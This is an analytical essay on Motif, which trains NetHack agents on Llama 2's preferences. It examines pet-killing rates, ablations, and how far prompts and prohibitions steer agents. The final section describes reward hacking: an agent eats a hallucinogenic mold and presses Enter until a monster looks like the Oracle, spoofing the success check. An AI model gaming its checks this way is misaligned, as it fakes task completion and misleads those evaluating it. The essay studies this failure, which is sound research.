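A NetHack agent could do the same with a door. Suppose a treasure worth 10 takes 100 steps to reach, and opening a door is worth 1 every time. If the agent can close and reopen the door in two steps, it earns 0.5 per step, compared with 0.1 per step for fetching the treasure. Llama 2 supplied the idea that doors are promising, and the count in the researchers' formula keeps the agent from opening the same door repeatedly.

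All this shows only that Llama 2's judgements resemble human teaching. That makes humanlike exploration more plausible, but a learner praised for opening doors may not end up playing the way its teacher plays.

### Why score-trained agents kill their pets

The clearest behavioural difference that Klissarov and colleagues measured concerns the kitten or little dog that starts the game at the hero's side.

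| Agent | How often it killed its pet |
|---|---|
| Score-trained | 99.4% ± 0.63 |
| Motif-only | 33.4% ± 25.14 |

The researchers give two reasons for the score-trained agent to attack its pet. Killing the pet earns points, as any other kill does. A living pet also kills newts and other monsters that the hero could have killed for points.

NetHackWiki's *Alignment record* lists a 15-point alignment penalty for killing a pet, three times the penalty for killing a peaceful creature without angering it first. But alignment is separate from the score, so training on score does little to teach an agent to avoid these penalties.

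According to the NetHack Wiki, a pet can help a player fight, warn of traps, show whether items are cursed, and steal from shops without angering the shopkeeper. Much of this was of little use to the agents, which had no action for picking up weapons or armour in the score task. For them, a pet mainly fought, and it killed some monsters the agents could have killed themselves. A person with the same actions and goal might also value a pet less.

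### Did Llama 2 save the kitten?

Klissarov and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that Motif's reward captures human intuition about pets. But the Motif-only agent was trained on Llama 2's preferences instead of the game score, so it also was not rewarded for the points that come from killing the pet. Without that reward, an agent might leave most pets alone even if Llama 2's preferences did not favor sparing them.

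The pet-killing rates of two other agents would separate these explanations. One is the combined agent, and the other received an equal reward for every message, with no judgement from Llama 2. The researchers trained both for other comparisons but did not publish these rates.

| | Without Llama 2's preferences | With Llama 2's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| With the game score | 99.4% (score-trained) | Not reported (combined) |
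| Without the game score | Not reported (equal reward for every message) | 33.4% (Motif-only) |

If the combined agent also spared most pets, Llama 2's preferences would have outweighed a direct incentive to kill. If it killed nearly all of them, the preferences would be too weak to matter when killing earned points. If the equal-reward agent also killed about a third of its pets, the lack of a score reward would be enough to explain the Motif-only result, without Llama 2's preferences.

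The details of the reward cast doubt on whether Llama 2 did much to protect the pet. Because of the cut-off, the agent loses nothing by kicking the kitten. The published lists contain no message about a pet's death, and the reward model might have given one a high reward, as it does "You kill the newt!" The pet also still competes with the agent for reward, though less strongly. If the dog kills the first gecko of the game, the agent misses a new message, but later geckos hardly matter.

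An agent can also spare its pet without looking after it, for example by going downstairs and leaving it behind. Küttler and colleagues included a task in their environment that is closer to what players do. It rewards the agent only if it reaches the stairs with the pet beside it. Motif's five test tasks did not include this one.

The paper does not say what the ± stands for or how many training runs the pet figures come from. If it is the standard deviation between runs, the agent in a typical run could have killed the pet anywhere from about 8% to 59% of the time. Such a range would make sense if the reward did not determine whether the agent killed the pet and each run developed its own habit. The difference between the two agents is still clear, because even 59% is far below 99.4%, and with ten runs the standard error of the average would be about 8 percentage points, against a gap of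 66.

The difference in behaviour is real. The agent trained on the game score almost always killed its pet, while Motif's agent, trained on Llama 2's preferences, killed its pet in one game out of three. Motif's agent also scored higher and lived longer, which makes its lower rate more impressive because it had more time to kill the pet. Most players would still consider that rate high, and it remains unknown whether the improvement came from Llama 2's preferences or just from removing the score.

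The missing figures would not be hard to get. Klissarov and colleagues have published their code, and at the speed they report, training the combined agent and the equal-reward agent ten times each would take about 23 days on one graphics processor, or a little over a day on twenty.

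## How much of the behaviour comes from the language model?

Llama 2's judgements helped Motif's agents succeed at NetHack. We don't yet know whether they also made the agents play more like people, because the tests that removed, weakened or replaced the language model measured the agents' success and not their style of play. *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, by one of Motif's lead authors, attributes the agents' cautious and exploratory play to the distilled reward. But that reward has several components, and any of them could have produced some of the effect.

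| Ingredient | What it could contribute |
|---|---|
| Llama 2's pretraining on text | Knowledge of NetHack and of what is generally useful |
| Llama 2's chat fine-tuning, a later stage of training on people's ratings of its answers | The tastes of the people who rated the answers |
| The prompt | The researchers' own description of good play |
| The repetition count | A preference for variety |
| The cut-off at the median | Rewards without penalties |
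| Messages from score-trained agents | The selection of events that Llama 2 judged |

### Taking Llama 2 out

Klissarov and colleagues trained some agents without using Llama 2 to judge messages, giving a reward of 1 for every message instead. The repetition count presumably still applied. If so, such an agent does best by producing as many different messages as it can. The first "It's solid stone." of the game earns the same reward as the first "You find a hidden passage."

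Klissarov and colleagues tried this reward on the score task, the level 4 staircase and the Oracle, both alone and together with the game's own reward. It did clearly worse than Motif. None of the alternatives they tested significantly beat the score-trained agent on score or made meaningful progress on the Oracle task. So variety alone does not explain Motif's success, and how Llama 2 ranked the messages mattered.

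However, the test changed two things at once, because a constant reward also removes the cut-off. The agent therefore receives a reward of 1 for a message about kicking the kitten, when it would receive nothing under Motif.

Comparing annotators of different sizes gives clearer evidence. The researchers had three versions of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), judge the same pairs of messages, then trained combined agents to reach dungeon level 3. The agents succeeded more often with larger annotators. Only the annotator changed, so the difference must come from the language model, though it could reflect fewer careless answers as well as better knowledge of the game.

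The 70-billion-parameter version also led to much more consistent success on the Oracle task. That result is harder to interpret as a sign of common sense, because most of the Motif agents' successes on that task were not genuine.

Size seems to matter less with newer models. Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference on the score and Oracle tasks, though with five training runs each, they could have missed a small difference. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) likewise found little difference between Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, another family of open models. They also found that the annotator did about as well when it chose without writing an analysis first. They suggest that judging game events depends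 more on general knowledge than on step-by-step reasoning. A small model from 2024 apparently had enough of that knowledge for the early levels of NetHack.

To examine this knowledge, the same researchers compared a reward learned from Llama 3's preferences with a NetHack agent's value function, its own estimate of future reward, at various stages of training. The learned reward matched the value function more closely as the agent improved, and more closely than it matched the game's own reward. The language model's preferences, formed without playing the game, therefore already reflected some of what an agent learns to value over hundreds of millions of steps. This is good evidence that the model encodes what leads to success in NetHack, but the comparison did not include people's habits of play.

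### The prior and the hint

Klissarov and colleagues deleted the standard prompt's hint about kills, gold and stairs to find out how much it contributed. They called the new version a zero-knowledge prompt, a slight exaggeration because it still included the game's name and a request for "progress" towards the game's goal.

Agents trained only on the resulting reward still did well on the score task, so Llama 2's output reflected the goals of NetHack even without the hint. Restoring the hint raised the score significantly, unsurprisingly, since the score counts kills, gold and depth. The hint might even make play less human by steering the agent towards points. Klissarov and colleagues did not report how long the zero-knowledge agents survived or how often they killed their pets.

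Klissarov and colleagues also did not test Llama 2 without its chat fine-tuning. They note that the model learned first from text written by people and then from people's preferences between answers, and they wonder whether the second stage affects the agent's behaviour. Their public code includes eight sets of annotations, covering different model sizes and prompts, all from chat models.

This gap bears on whose values reach the agent. Llama 2 may rank kicking a kitten low because NetHack guides explain that pets are useful, in which case the reward reflects what players value. Or it may do so because the people who rated chatbot answers, who may never have heard of NetHack, disliked cruelty to animals.

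### A reward that only matches words

Zheng and colleagues' ONI system merges Motif's three stages into one by having a language model evaluate messages while the agent plays. The agent never waits for the answers, so training runs at 80% to 95% of its normal speed. Zheng and colleagues tried three ways to turn the language model's answers into a reward.

| Version | Question for the language model | Reward before the repetition count |
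|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Is this message helpful? | 1 if the model has labelled this exact message helpful, otherwise 0 |
| Classification | Is this message helpful? | 1 if a small network, trained on the labels, predicts "helpful", otherwise 0 |
| Ranking | Which of these two messages is better? | A graded score, as in Motif |

Classification did best and matched Motif on most tasks. Retrieval, a lookup table, often came close. Ranking was not significantly better than classification, even though the yes-or-no labels don't distinguish a few gold pieces from a rare treasure. When the researchers discarded 99% of the labels, retrieval did much worse but classification held up, because its network could generalise to messages similar to the labelled ones.

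A rough list of good messages was enough for these tasks. Zheng and colleagues suspect this is because all the tasks take place early in the game, where the same few helpful messages keep coming up. They expect finer judgements to matter more where events are more varied.

Their prompt also contained more of the answer than Motif's did. It repeated Motif's hint and added sample messages with the correct labels. Messages about killing a goblin, hearing someone count money and picking up five gold pieces were labelled "extremely helpful", and one about a closed door was labelled neutral.

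For comparison, Zheng and colleagues built a reward that uses no large language model at all. It starts from word vectors, lists of numbers that a simpler program has learned from text, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Adding up the vectors of all the words in a message gives one vector, v(m), for the whole message. The same sum for the hint gives v(goal). The reward is

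R(m) = cos(v(m), v(goal)) / N(m)³

where N(m) is Motif's repetition count and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "You kill the newt!" should do well by this measure because the hint mentions killing monsters. Researchers call this a bag-of-words method because it ignores word order. "You kill the jackal" and "The jackal kills you" would get nearly the same reward, though one is a small victory and the other is the end of the game.

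Even so, agents trained with the bag-of-words reward matched Motif or came close to it. This casts doubt on the idea that Motif's success depends on common sense. A person opens a door expecting to find something behind it, but this reward measures only how closely a message's vocabulary resembles that of a sentence the researchers wrote.

Motif's recipe therefore does well with either Llama 2 or the hint alone. When Motif uses both, we cannot tell from a good result which one was responsible.

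The bag-of-words result has limits. Word vectors also come from human writing, so they carry a limited prior of their own, such as the association between "newt" and "monster". When Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues compared four ways of getting a reward from a pretrained model, a similarity-based reward came last overall. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because they used a different program to turn text into vectors and gave their agents no reward from the environment. Zheng and colleagues found that the bag-of-words reward failed on instructions containing "do not", while a language model succeeded.

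### Why the agents don't farm

Motif's agents look humanlike partly because they keep moving on to new things, and much of this behaviour comes from the repetition count.

Klissarov and colleagues found that without the count, the agents endlessly pursued equipment they could not pick up. The count compensated for Llama 2's unsuitable advice by making each failed attempt less attractive than the last. The score stayed similar across a wide range of exponents, so the count's exact strength mattered little. The bag-of-words reward depends even more on the count, since agents without it failed completely on all three tasks that Zheng and colleagues tried.

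A language model can discourage repetition if researchers set it up to do so. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues removed the count and showed the annotator pairs of sequences of play instead of single observations, with a prompt that steered it away from repetitive sequences. Their agents did about as well as agents trained with the count. Performance collapsed unless both the annotator judged the agent's play during training, rather than a fixed collection from beforehand, and the reward model took recent history into account. Motif met neither condition. Even in the later experiment, the researchers supplied the instruction to avoid repetition.

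The information an annotator receives can limit it in other ways. *MaestroMotif* found that messages alone gave too little context for teaching separate skills, such as trading with shopkeepers or finding the stairs up. It added the hero's dungeon level and experience level, and showed the annotator how these and the message had changed over 100 steps. An annotator with that information could prefer a descent by an experienced hero to one by a beginner, which Motif's annotator could not do.

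### Approval without prohibition

The cut-off at the median removes half of what Llama 2 expressed. Here is an invented example, using scores that the researchers have already rescaled to an average of 0:

| Message | Llama 2's rescaled score | Reward after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| "The door opens." | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "It's solid stone." | −0.2 | 0 |
| "You kick the kitten." | −2.0 | 0 |

Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off loses meaning at the bottom of the scale, but they accept this because the cut-off reduces noise.

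Their caution is reasonable, because harmless swaps with the kitten also rank near the bottom. Penalising every swap would give the agent an incentive to get rid of the pet.

Even without the cut-off, Llama 2's negative score would not work as a prohibition, because the repetition count would weaken it. With a score of −2, the first kick would subtract 2 points, the second 0.25 and the third about 0.07. A hundred kicks would subtract only about 2.4 in total, so an agent that had kicked once would have little reason to stop. Dividing by the count makes sense for discoveries, which lose their value when repeated, but repeating a harmful act does not make it more acceptable.

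The cut-off also depends on the score-trained agents, because it is the median of the messages in their games. If more of those messages had been terrible, some mediocre ones would have moved into the upper half and earned rewards.

Moving the cut-off over a wide range made little difference to the score, which shows that an agent can score well without Llama 2's low ratings. However, the score was always unlikely to reflect the restraint a person shows towards a pet. ONI's best version loses the same information earlier, when the language model labels each message. Its prompt allows only one label for "extremely helpful" messages and another for everything else, so harmful and dull events both get no reward.

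Llama 2 may have approved of some messages only because it is biased towards longer ones. Klissarov and colleagues warn that this bias may have made the reward worse. NetHack often prints several events from the same turn together, such as the hero's blow and the monster's bite, so long messages tend to come from fights. Each combination of events is worded differently and counted separately, which leaves plenty of new messages to collect. The bias could therefore explain some of the Motif-only agent's extra fighting, which was one of the main signs that it played like a person. It can't explain all of Llama 2's preferences, because the short "The door opens." ranks near the top and several long messages rank near the bottom. Anyone could use the published annotations to check how often Llama 2 preferred the longer message.

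### Does the reward depend on good players?

Llama 2 judged messages from agents that had trained on the game score, so some of Motif's skill may have come from those agents. Klissarov and colleagues tested this by restricting the data in two ways. In one test, they removed every pair that included a message from a game that scored above a limit of 1,300, 1,000, 700 or 400 points. In the other, they removed the best and worst games, from 5% to 35% at each end.

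Combined agents did almost as well when the limit was 700 points, or when the researchers removed a quarter of the games from each end. Those restrictions left about 100,000 pairs, a fifth of the original number. Performance collapsed only under the most severe restrictions, which left a few tens of thousands of pairs. The collapse could be due to the small number of pairs, the poor play or the lack of variety.

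ONI gives a stronger answer, because it performs about as well without using any messages from score-trained agents. The annotator therefore doesn't need data from competent players, but common messages must be included often enough in the data it labels. Agents failed to learn when Zheng and colleagues stored each distinct message only once before drawing pairs for the ranking version. The blank message, which agents see constantly, became one of about 70,000 entries, so it rarely appeared in the pairs given to the language model.

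### An experiment that would settle it

Dharna and colleagues describe Motif's reward as a language model's estimate of "what looks like progress in NetHack", and these experiments also used progress as their measure.

Researchers could test for humanlike play by training agents without the game's reward, changing one component at a time, and comparing how the agents play.

| Reward for the agent | What the comparison with standard Motif tests |
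|---|---|
| Llama 2's scores, standard prompt | – |
| The same scores, shuffled at random among the messages | Llama 2's judgement as a whole |
| Llama 2's scores, zero-knowledge prompt | The researchers' hint |
| Bag-of-words similarity to the hint | Anything Llama 2 adds to the hint's vocabulary |
| Scores from Llama 2 without chat fine-tuning | The influence of chat fine-tuning |
| Llama 2's scores, with low ones kept as penalties that don't shrink | The loss of disapproval |

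Shuffling the rewards among the messages is a better control than a constant reward, because it removes only the connection between a message's meaning and its value. The range of rewards, the cut-off and the count stay the same. The test would need several shuffles, since any single one might favour doors or kittens by chance.

For each agent, the researchers would record how often it killed its pet and the hero's health and experience at each descent. They would also measure how much its early situations overlapped with those of experienced players in the same role. The overlap between those players would serve as a baseline.

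Ten training runs for each of the six rewards would take about 70 days on one graphics processor, or three and a half days on twenty. The published annotations already cover the standard and zero-knowledge prompts. The model without chat fine-tuning would need a new set, which would take roughly 360 processor hours to produce. Its prompt would probably also need some sample comparisons, because the model hasn't been trained to follow instructions.

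If the agents with shuffled scores spared their pets and descended as carefully as Motif's agents, Llama 2's judgement would not explain either habit. If the bag-of-words agents matched Motif's, the researchers' one-sentence hint could explain how Motif's agents play as well as why they succeed. The evidence for the language model's prior would be strong if the zero-knowledge agents played clearly more like experienced people than either of these groups.

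## How far can a prompt steer the agent?

Klissarov and colleagues changed one instruction in Llama 2's prompt to train agents that collected twice as much gold or killed more than twice as many monsters. The new instructions also contained prohibitions, and the published results don't show whether the agents obeyed them.

### Three instructions, three agents

The researchers took the zero-knowledge prompt, which has no hint about good play, and added a different instruction for each of three agents.

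| Agent | Llama 2 should prefer | Llama 2 should never prefer | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | Collecting as much gold as possible | Raising the score in other ways, such as fighting, or going down the dungeon | 106% more gold (64% to 157%) |
| Descender | Going down as far as possible | Raising the score, for example by fighting, or collecting any gold | 17% more descents (9% to 26%) |
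| Monster Slayer | Fighting, for instance killing monsters | Collecting any gold or going down the dungeon | 150% more kills (140% to 161%) |

The gains are averages over five training runs, and they compare each agent with one trained under the unaltered zero-knowledge prompt.

Steering an agent this way is much slower than giving it an order. Each instruction required new judgements from Llama 2, a new reward model and a new agent trained from scratch. At the reported speeds, that takes about 16 days of GPU time.

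Motif's repetition count probably helps explain why the Descender gained least. The message "You descend the stairs." is the same on every level, so a tenth descent earns almost no reward, however highly Llama 2 ranks it. Messages about gold and monsters still earn the full reward when a new amount or a new kind of monster changes the wording. The ban on fighting may also have limited the Descender's gain, because a hero who doesn't fight stays weak.

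Ideally, an agent's behaviour would depend on a prompt's meaning and not its wording. When the researchers reworded the standard prompt without changing its meaning, the score stayed about the same, though the agent's approach to the Oracle task changed completely.

### What became of the prohibitions

For each agent, Klissarov and colleagues reported only the measure that its instruction was meant to increase. The Gold Collector found more gold, but they did not report how many monsters it killed or how deep it went. The full result would include gold, depth and kills for each of the three agents.

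The agents may well have broken some of the rules, because the cut-off leaves Motif's reward without penalties. Even if Llama 2 follows the Gold Collector's instruction and ranks "You descend the stairs." last, descending costs the agent nothing. Here is an invented example, in which each level has three piles of gold of different sizes and picking up a pile earns 1:

| | Agent stays on level 1 | Agent goes down to level 2 |
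|---|---|---|
| Gold on level 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Taking the stairs | – | 0 |
| Gold on level 2 | – | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 6 |

The agent gets twice as much reward by breaking the rule. To keep it on level 1, the penalty for taking the stairs would have to be greater than 3. Killing a monster that stands between the hero and some gold likewise increases the agent's reward. So even if Llama 2 followed the instruction perfectly in its judgements, the agent trained on those judgements could still violate it.

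The annotations for all three instructions are public. Training five agents on each would take about 17 days on one graphics processor, so filling in the missing numbers would not be difficult.

### Two goals made of the same words

Zheng and colleagues trained agents, without any reward from the game, for two opposite goals: "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold". They measured how well the agents followed both halves of each instruction. They reused Motif's full wording for the Gold Collector and the Monster Slayer.

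When Llama 3.1 labelled the messages, one agent focused on gold and the other on fighting. With the bag-of-words reward, which ignores word order, the two agents behaved almost identically.

The short versions of the goals show why. Both consist of the same seven words, so their word vectors add up to the same sum:

v(collect) + v(gold) + v(but) + v(do) + v(not) + v(kill) + v(monsters)

Every message therefore gets the same reward under either goal. The full instructions differ by a few more words, but both mention gold, combat, killing monsters and going down the dungeon.

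This result partly resolves the doubt raised when the bag-of-words reward matched Motif on ordinary tasks. Matching words is enough when the instruction lists only good things, but when it also lists things to avoid, the reward has to distinguish between the two, as the language model's labels did.

The comparison was not quite fair, however, because the language model had examples to imitate, unlike the bag-of-words method. Zheng and colleagues changed the labels on the model's sample messages to suit each goal. They labelled a message about picking up five gold pieces as unhelpful under the combat goal, and one about killing a goblin as unhelpful under the gold goal. The model could have imitated these labels without using the prohibition.

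The results also show only what each agent emphasised. An agent that fully obeyed "do not kill monsters" would have almost no kills, not just fewer than a dedicated fighter. Both instructions prohibited going down the dungeon, but the published comparison covers only gold and kills.

Other recent work suggests that prohibitions need to be tested separately. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) notes that most research on how language models follow instructions has studied what to do, not what to avoid. It also distinguishes understanding a prohibition from complying with it, since a model can understand one and still violate it. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) tested π0.5, a model that controls robots, on simulated tasks whose instructions included an explicit exclusion. The model succeeded 2.60% of the time. With a small added component trained to handle negation, it succeeded 88.45% of the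 time and still followed ordinary instructions as well as before. These tests didn't involve Motif's agents, but they show that a model's success at following ordinary instructions is poor evidence that it will obey prohibitions.

### The combat instruction and the little dog

Under the standard prompt, messages about kicking at a kitten and a little dog ranked near the bottom. To see what each new instruction changed, Klissarov and colleagues compared every message's rank with its rank under the zero-knowledge prompt and listed the ten that had risen most. The Monster Slayer's list included "Really attack the little dog?" The researchers concluded that the reward had begun to encourage attacks on the pet, because the instruction favours combat whatever the target.

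The list shows changes in rank, so a message on it may have risen a long way and still bring little reward. This message is also a question that appears before the attack. Any reward arrives with the question, so the agent could collect it, answer no and spare the dog. Klissarov and colleagues did not report how often the Monster Slayer killed its pet, so nobody can yet compare it with the standard Motif-only agent, which killed its pet in about a third of its games.

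Other messages on the same list include "You miss the newt.", "The goblin hits!" and "The jackal bites!" Someone who asks for a monster slayer presumably wants the hero to hit the monsters, but Llama 2 seems to have given credit for any sign of a fight, including wounds to the hero.

On this evidence, Llama 2's earlier restraint towards pets looks more like a default that one sentence could remove than a value, reflecting only what the model treated as good play when it had no other instructions. The combat instruction didn't mention pets, and a person who disliked cruelty to animals would probably have taken it to mean fighting monsters and left the dog alone.

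But the form of the question may also be responsible. Llama 2 was asked which of two messages better fitted a preference for combat, and a question about attacking the dog fits better than "It's solid stone." Choosing that message doesn't require approving of the attack. Llama 2 could have answered None, but that option was meant for pairs in which neither message was better, not as a way to object.

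Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing the prompt slightly. They could ask for combat with hostile monsters only. If the attack on the dog then fell back to the bottom, Llama 2 had interpreted "combat" too broadly. They could also ask Llama 2 to judge each message separately. If it rejected the attack when judging it alone but still preferred it in comparisons, the comparisons had masked its objection to the attack.

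It is often useful for an instruction to override an agent's default behavior. Speedrunners, for example, leave levels unexplored, so an agent that always explored them could never learn to play like one. In the case of the dog, though, the instruction removed a restraint that its writers had not mentioned and probably had not thought about.

### Skills in words, plans in code

*MaestroMotif*, by several of the same researchers, replaces Motif's single reward with separate skills, which it combines using code. It works in five steps.

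1. The researchers describe five skills in words. The Discoverer explores the current level, fights and collects items. The Descender and the Ascender look for stairs. The Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to find out whether items are cursed.
2. Llama 3.1 compares pairs of observations with each skill in mind, and the researchers train a separate reward on each set of answers. The observations come from games by Motif agents and from the human games that Hambro and colleagues collected.
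3. A larger version of Llama 3.1 writes code that decides when each skill may start and stop. The Merchant, for example, needs a shopkeeper nearby.
4. The larger model also writes a program that switches between the skills during training. The hero explores each level on the way down and again on the way back up, with interruptions for shops and altars. A single neural network learns all five skills, with no reward from the game.
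5. When a user describes a task, the larger model writes a new program that chooses among the finished skills. It tests the program on a simple simulation, which it also writes, and makes up to three revisions. The agent needs no further training.

The program for a new task costs a few cents and takes less than a minute to write, so a user can change the agent's instructions as often as they like.

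The researchers tested the system on tasks from early in the game. For comparison, they trained a separate Motif agent for each task and also had Llama choose the actions itself.

| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif | Llama choosing actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon | 46% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Reach Delphi, the Oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown, deeper in the Mines | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |
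| Shop transactions (average number) | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Items checked for curses (average number) | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0 |

An agent trained on each task's own reward plus the game score reached the Mines in 3.2% of its games and never reached Delphi or Minetown.

Three further tasks each combined several goals. In one, the hero had to stay on the first level until it reached experience level 4, then find a shopkeeper and sell an item, then survive for another 300 steps. MaestroMotif succeeded in 7.1% of games on this task, and in 24.8% and 7.9% on the other two. The alternatives never succeeded on any of the three.

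More detailed prompts alone did not produce these results. When the researchers put all of MaestroMotif's instructions into Motif's prompt, Motif still reached the Mines 9% of the time and reached Delphi slightly less often than before. Motif's reward is based on one message at a time, so it cannot represent instructions that use "until" or "then". A program can store the hero's experience level in a variable and wait until it reaches 4 before calling the Descender. A program also comes much closer to prohibiting a skill than a reward of 0 does, because it withholds the skill regardless of what the agent might gain by using it.

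The researchers also wrote prohibitions into the skill descriptions. They told Llama 3.1 to refuse above all else to anger the hero's god, and warned it against stealing from shops when it judged the Merchant skill. These concerns therefore came from the researchers, who knew the game well enough to foresee such problems. The rewards use an even stricter cut-off than Motif's, at the 85th percentile for most skills and the 95th for the Discoverer, so a message that breaks these rules still earns 0 rather than a penalty. The researchers report successes and transactions, but not how often the agent stole or angered the god.

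Code can also fail to carry out an instruction as intended. One of the combined tasks requires the hero to find the Gnomish Mines, eat there after getting hungry, and only then go to Delphi. In the published program, the variable that records the meal changes to "true" as soon as the program calls the Discoverer, before the hero has eaten. In a later step, the model connects such variables to the state of the game, so the finished system may not have had this fault. But anyone who reads the program can find the mistake, whereas a mistaken preference in Motif is hidden in a neural network's weights.

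### Skills written by hand

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, published in September 2026, divides the work the other way round. People wrote the skills as code, and a language model chooses among them during play. The library, CodeHack, has 78 skills for NetHack, such as exploring, fighting at close range and resting until healthy. Each skill runs until it finishes, the hero loses health, or a hostile monster comes within reach. The language model then decides what to do next.

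Fourteen language models played the game without being trained for it. Each played with only the basic game actions, with only the skills, and with both.

| Average over 14 models | Basic actions | Skills | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards winning | 0.69% | 1.98% | 1.88% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.88 | 2.79 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $0.59 | $1.36 |

The skills nearly tripled progress and cut the cost by 86%, mainly because the model made about a fifth as many decisions. GPT-5, the strongest of the 14 models, reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of its games with skills and in 3% with basic actions. The researchers say it is still far from solving the game.

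Training two smaller models on the game score increased the advantage of skills over basic actions. The average gain in dungeon level with skills was 7.2 times the gain with basic actions. One of the two models, Qwen 3.5 with four billion parameters, went from level 2.45 to 5.51 with skills and from 1.17 to 1.54 with basic actions.

A fixed set of skills also limits which instructions an agent can carry out. In one game, a guard found GPT-5's hero in a vault and demanded that it drop its gold. CodeHack had no skill for that, so GPT-5 could not have complied with skills alone. After trying several things that didn't help, it used basic actions to drop all 650 gold pieces and walk out.

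The same limitation could enforce a ban. If no skill in the library could attack a pet, an agent restricted to skills would struggle to kill one, even under a combat prompt. Restoring the basic actions would again allow useful acts such as dropping gold, but also attacks on pets. The study measured progress and cost, not whether the agents obeyed prohibitions, so it did not test this.

### Cases the instruction leaves out

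An agent that follows an instruction and an agent that shares the intention behind it behave alike only in the cases the instruction covers, and an instruction of one or two sentences covers very few.

Llama 2 handled some of these cases sensibly. The Gold Collector's instruction didn't mention doors, but "The door resists!" was among the messages that rose most under it. Klissarov and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama 2 predicted gold behind the door, which would make opening it an unstated step toward the goal. The evidence is mixed, though, because "It's solid stone." also rose under the gold instruction, and running into a wall doesn't help the agent find gold.

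Llama 2 did worse with unstated limits. People who ask for a monster slayer assume that it should not attack its pet and that it should win its fights, but Llama 2's preferences under the combat instruction reflected neither assumption. *MaestroMotif* addressed this kind of problem by stating limits explicitly, which works only for problems that someone has foreseen.

To test whether an agent shares the intention behind an instruction, researchers need to measure something the instruction doesn't mention but its writer would care about. For the Monster Slayer, this could be the number of dead pets, and for the Gold Collector, the number of thefts from shops. None of these studies reports such a figure for an agent it steered with an instruction.

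## Why did a NetHack agent learn to fake reaching its goal?

The agent learned to fake a visit to the Oracle because the task's success check counted a hallucinated Oracle as the real one. Motif's distilled reward made the agent capable enough to discover this, and nothing in that reward could discourage the agent from exploiting it.

### A yellow mold on the first level

Before Motif, according to Klissarov and colleagues, only methods that learned from human demonstrations had made meaningful progress towards finding the Oracle. Their combined agent succeeded in about 30% of its games. When they looked at how it played, they found that it almost never went past the first level, although the Oracle lives on level five or deeper. It did this instead:

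1. The hero stays near the surface and survives for thousands of steps, until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse.
3. The hero starts to hallucinate, and the game now draws monsters as other, randomly chosen creatures, such as a yeti.
4. The hero finds another monster and stays close to it without attacking.
5. The monster's appearance keeps changing until it happens to be the Oracle's, and the environment declares the task complete.

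The last step works because the environment checks only whether the screen shows the Oracle's symbol in a cell near the hero's. During a hallucination, that symbol can stand for a jackal. Motif's lead authors called this wireheading, which means tampering with the sensor that a reward depends on without changing the world it should measure.

The agent found the trick by trial and error, and its reward was the same whether the Oracle was real or hallucinated. Llama 2 did not suggest the trick, since it had finished comparing messages before the agent began to train and its prompt never mentioned the Oracle. People exploit NetHack's rules too, but a player who set out to visit the Oracle would be unlikely to count a hallucinated one.

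A NetHack player doubted that the trick could work so often. The game has about 385 types of monster, so if all are equally likely, each new appearance has a 1 in 385 chance of being the Oracle. The chance of seeing her at least once in n appearances is

1 − (384/385)ⁿ

which reaches 30% only after about 137 appearances. A beginner's hero would be unlikely to survive 137 turns beside a monster without fighting back, and the hallucination lasts only about 200 turns.

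One of Motif's lead authors re-examined the agent's behaviour and found that pressing Enter changes the hallucinated appearances without advancing the game's clock, so the monster never gets a turn to attack. The agent stands next to the monster and presses Enter until the monster looks like the Oracle.

| Presses of Enter | Chance that the Oracle has appeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 137 | 30% |
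| 267 | 50% |
| 886 | 90% |

In the original version of the environment, Küttler and colleagues slightly discouraged wasted keypresses by subtracting 0.001 from the reward for any action that did not advance the game clock. If Motif's version kept that penalty, 886 presses would lose the agent less than 1 point, against a reward of 50 for success. Since the agent could keep trying with so little loss, the final step should rarely have failed. Most of the unsuccessful games probably went wrong earlier, because no yellow mold turned up or the hero died first.

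### Five hundred points against a tenth of a point

The weights that Klissarov and colleagues chose gave the combined agent a reward of 500 for success and at most 0.1 for a message with a score of 1.

To see how lopsided this is, suppose a game lasts 5,000 steps and 20% of the screens show a message. Suppose also, very generously, that every message is new and has a score of 1. The agent would collect

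5,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 100

from the distilled reward over the whole game. A trick that succeeds in 30% of games brings in 0.3 × 500 = 150 on average. Even if the agent had to give up everything that Llama 2 approved of, the trick would still pay better.

A low score for the message that appears when the hero eats the mold could not have stopped this behavior either. The cut-off at the median turns low scores into zeros. A reward can fall below zero only if the median is below the average, and then only slightly, for messages that score between the two. Even if the researchers had kept low scores as penalties, the message would have needed a score of −1,500 from Llama 2 to cancel an average gain of 150 at a weight of 0.1. The researchers had rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1, so no real message comes anywhere near that.

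Llama 2's preferences may have helped the agent find the trick. Its most preferred messages include "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" and a similar question about a partly eaten rothe. The reward model scores new messages by how closely they resemble familiar ones, so the same question about a yellow mold probably earned a reward too. NetHack also puts random monster names into its messages while the hero hallucinates. A blow that would normally repeat an old message can then produce a new one, which earns the full reward under Motif's repetition count.

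One message about hallucination does appear among the least preferred: "Everything looks SO boring now." The game prints it when a hallucination wears off. If the researchers had kept the penalties, the agent would have lost a fraction of a point when it stopped hallucinating.

The distilled reward also helps to explain how the hero survived long enough to meet a mold. After discounting, a reward of 500 that lies 2,000 steps ahead is worth

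500 × 0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000001

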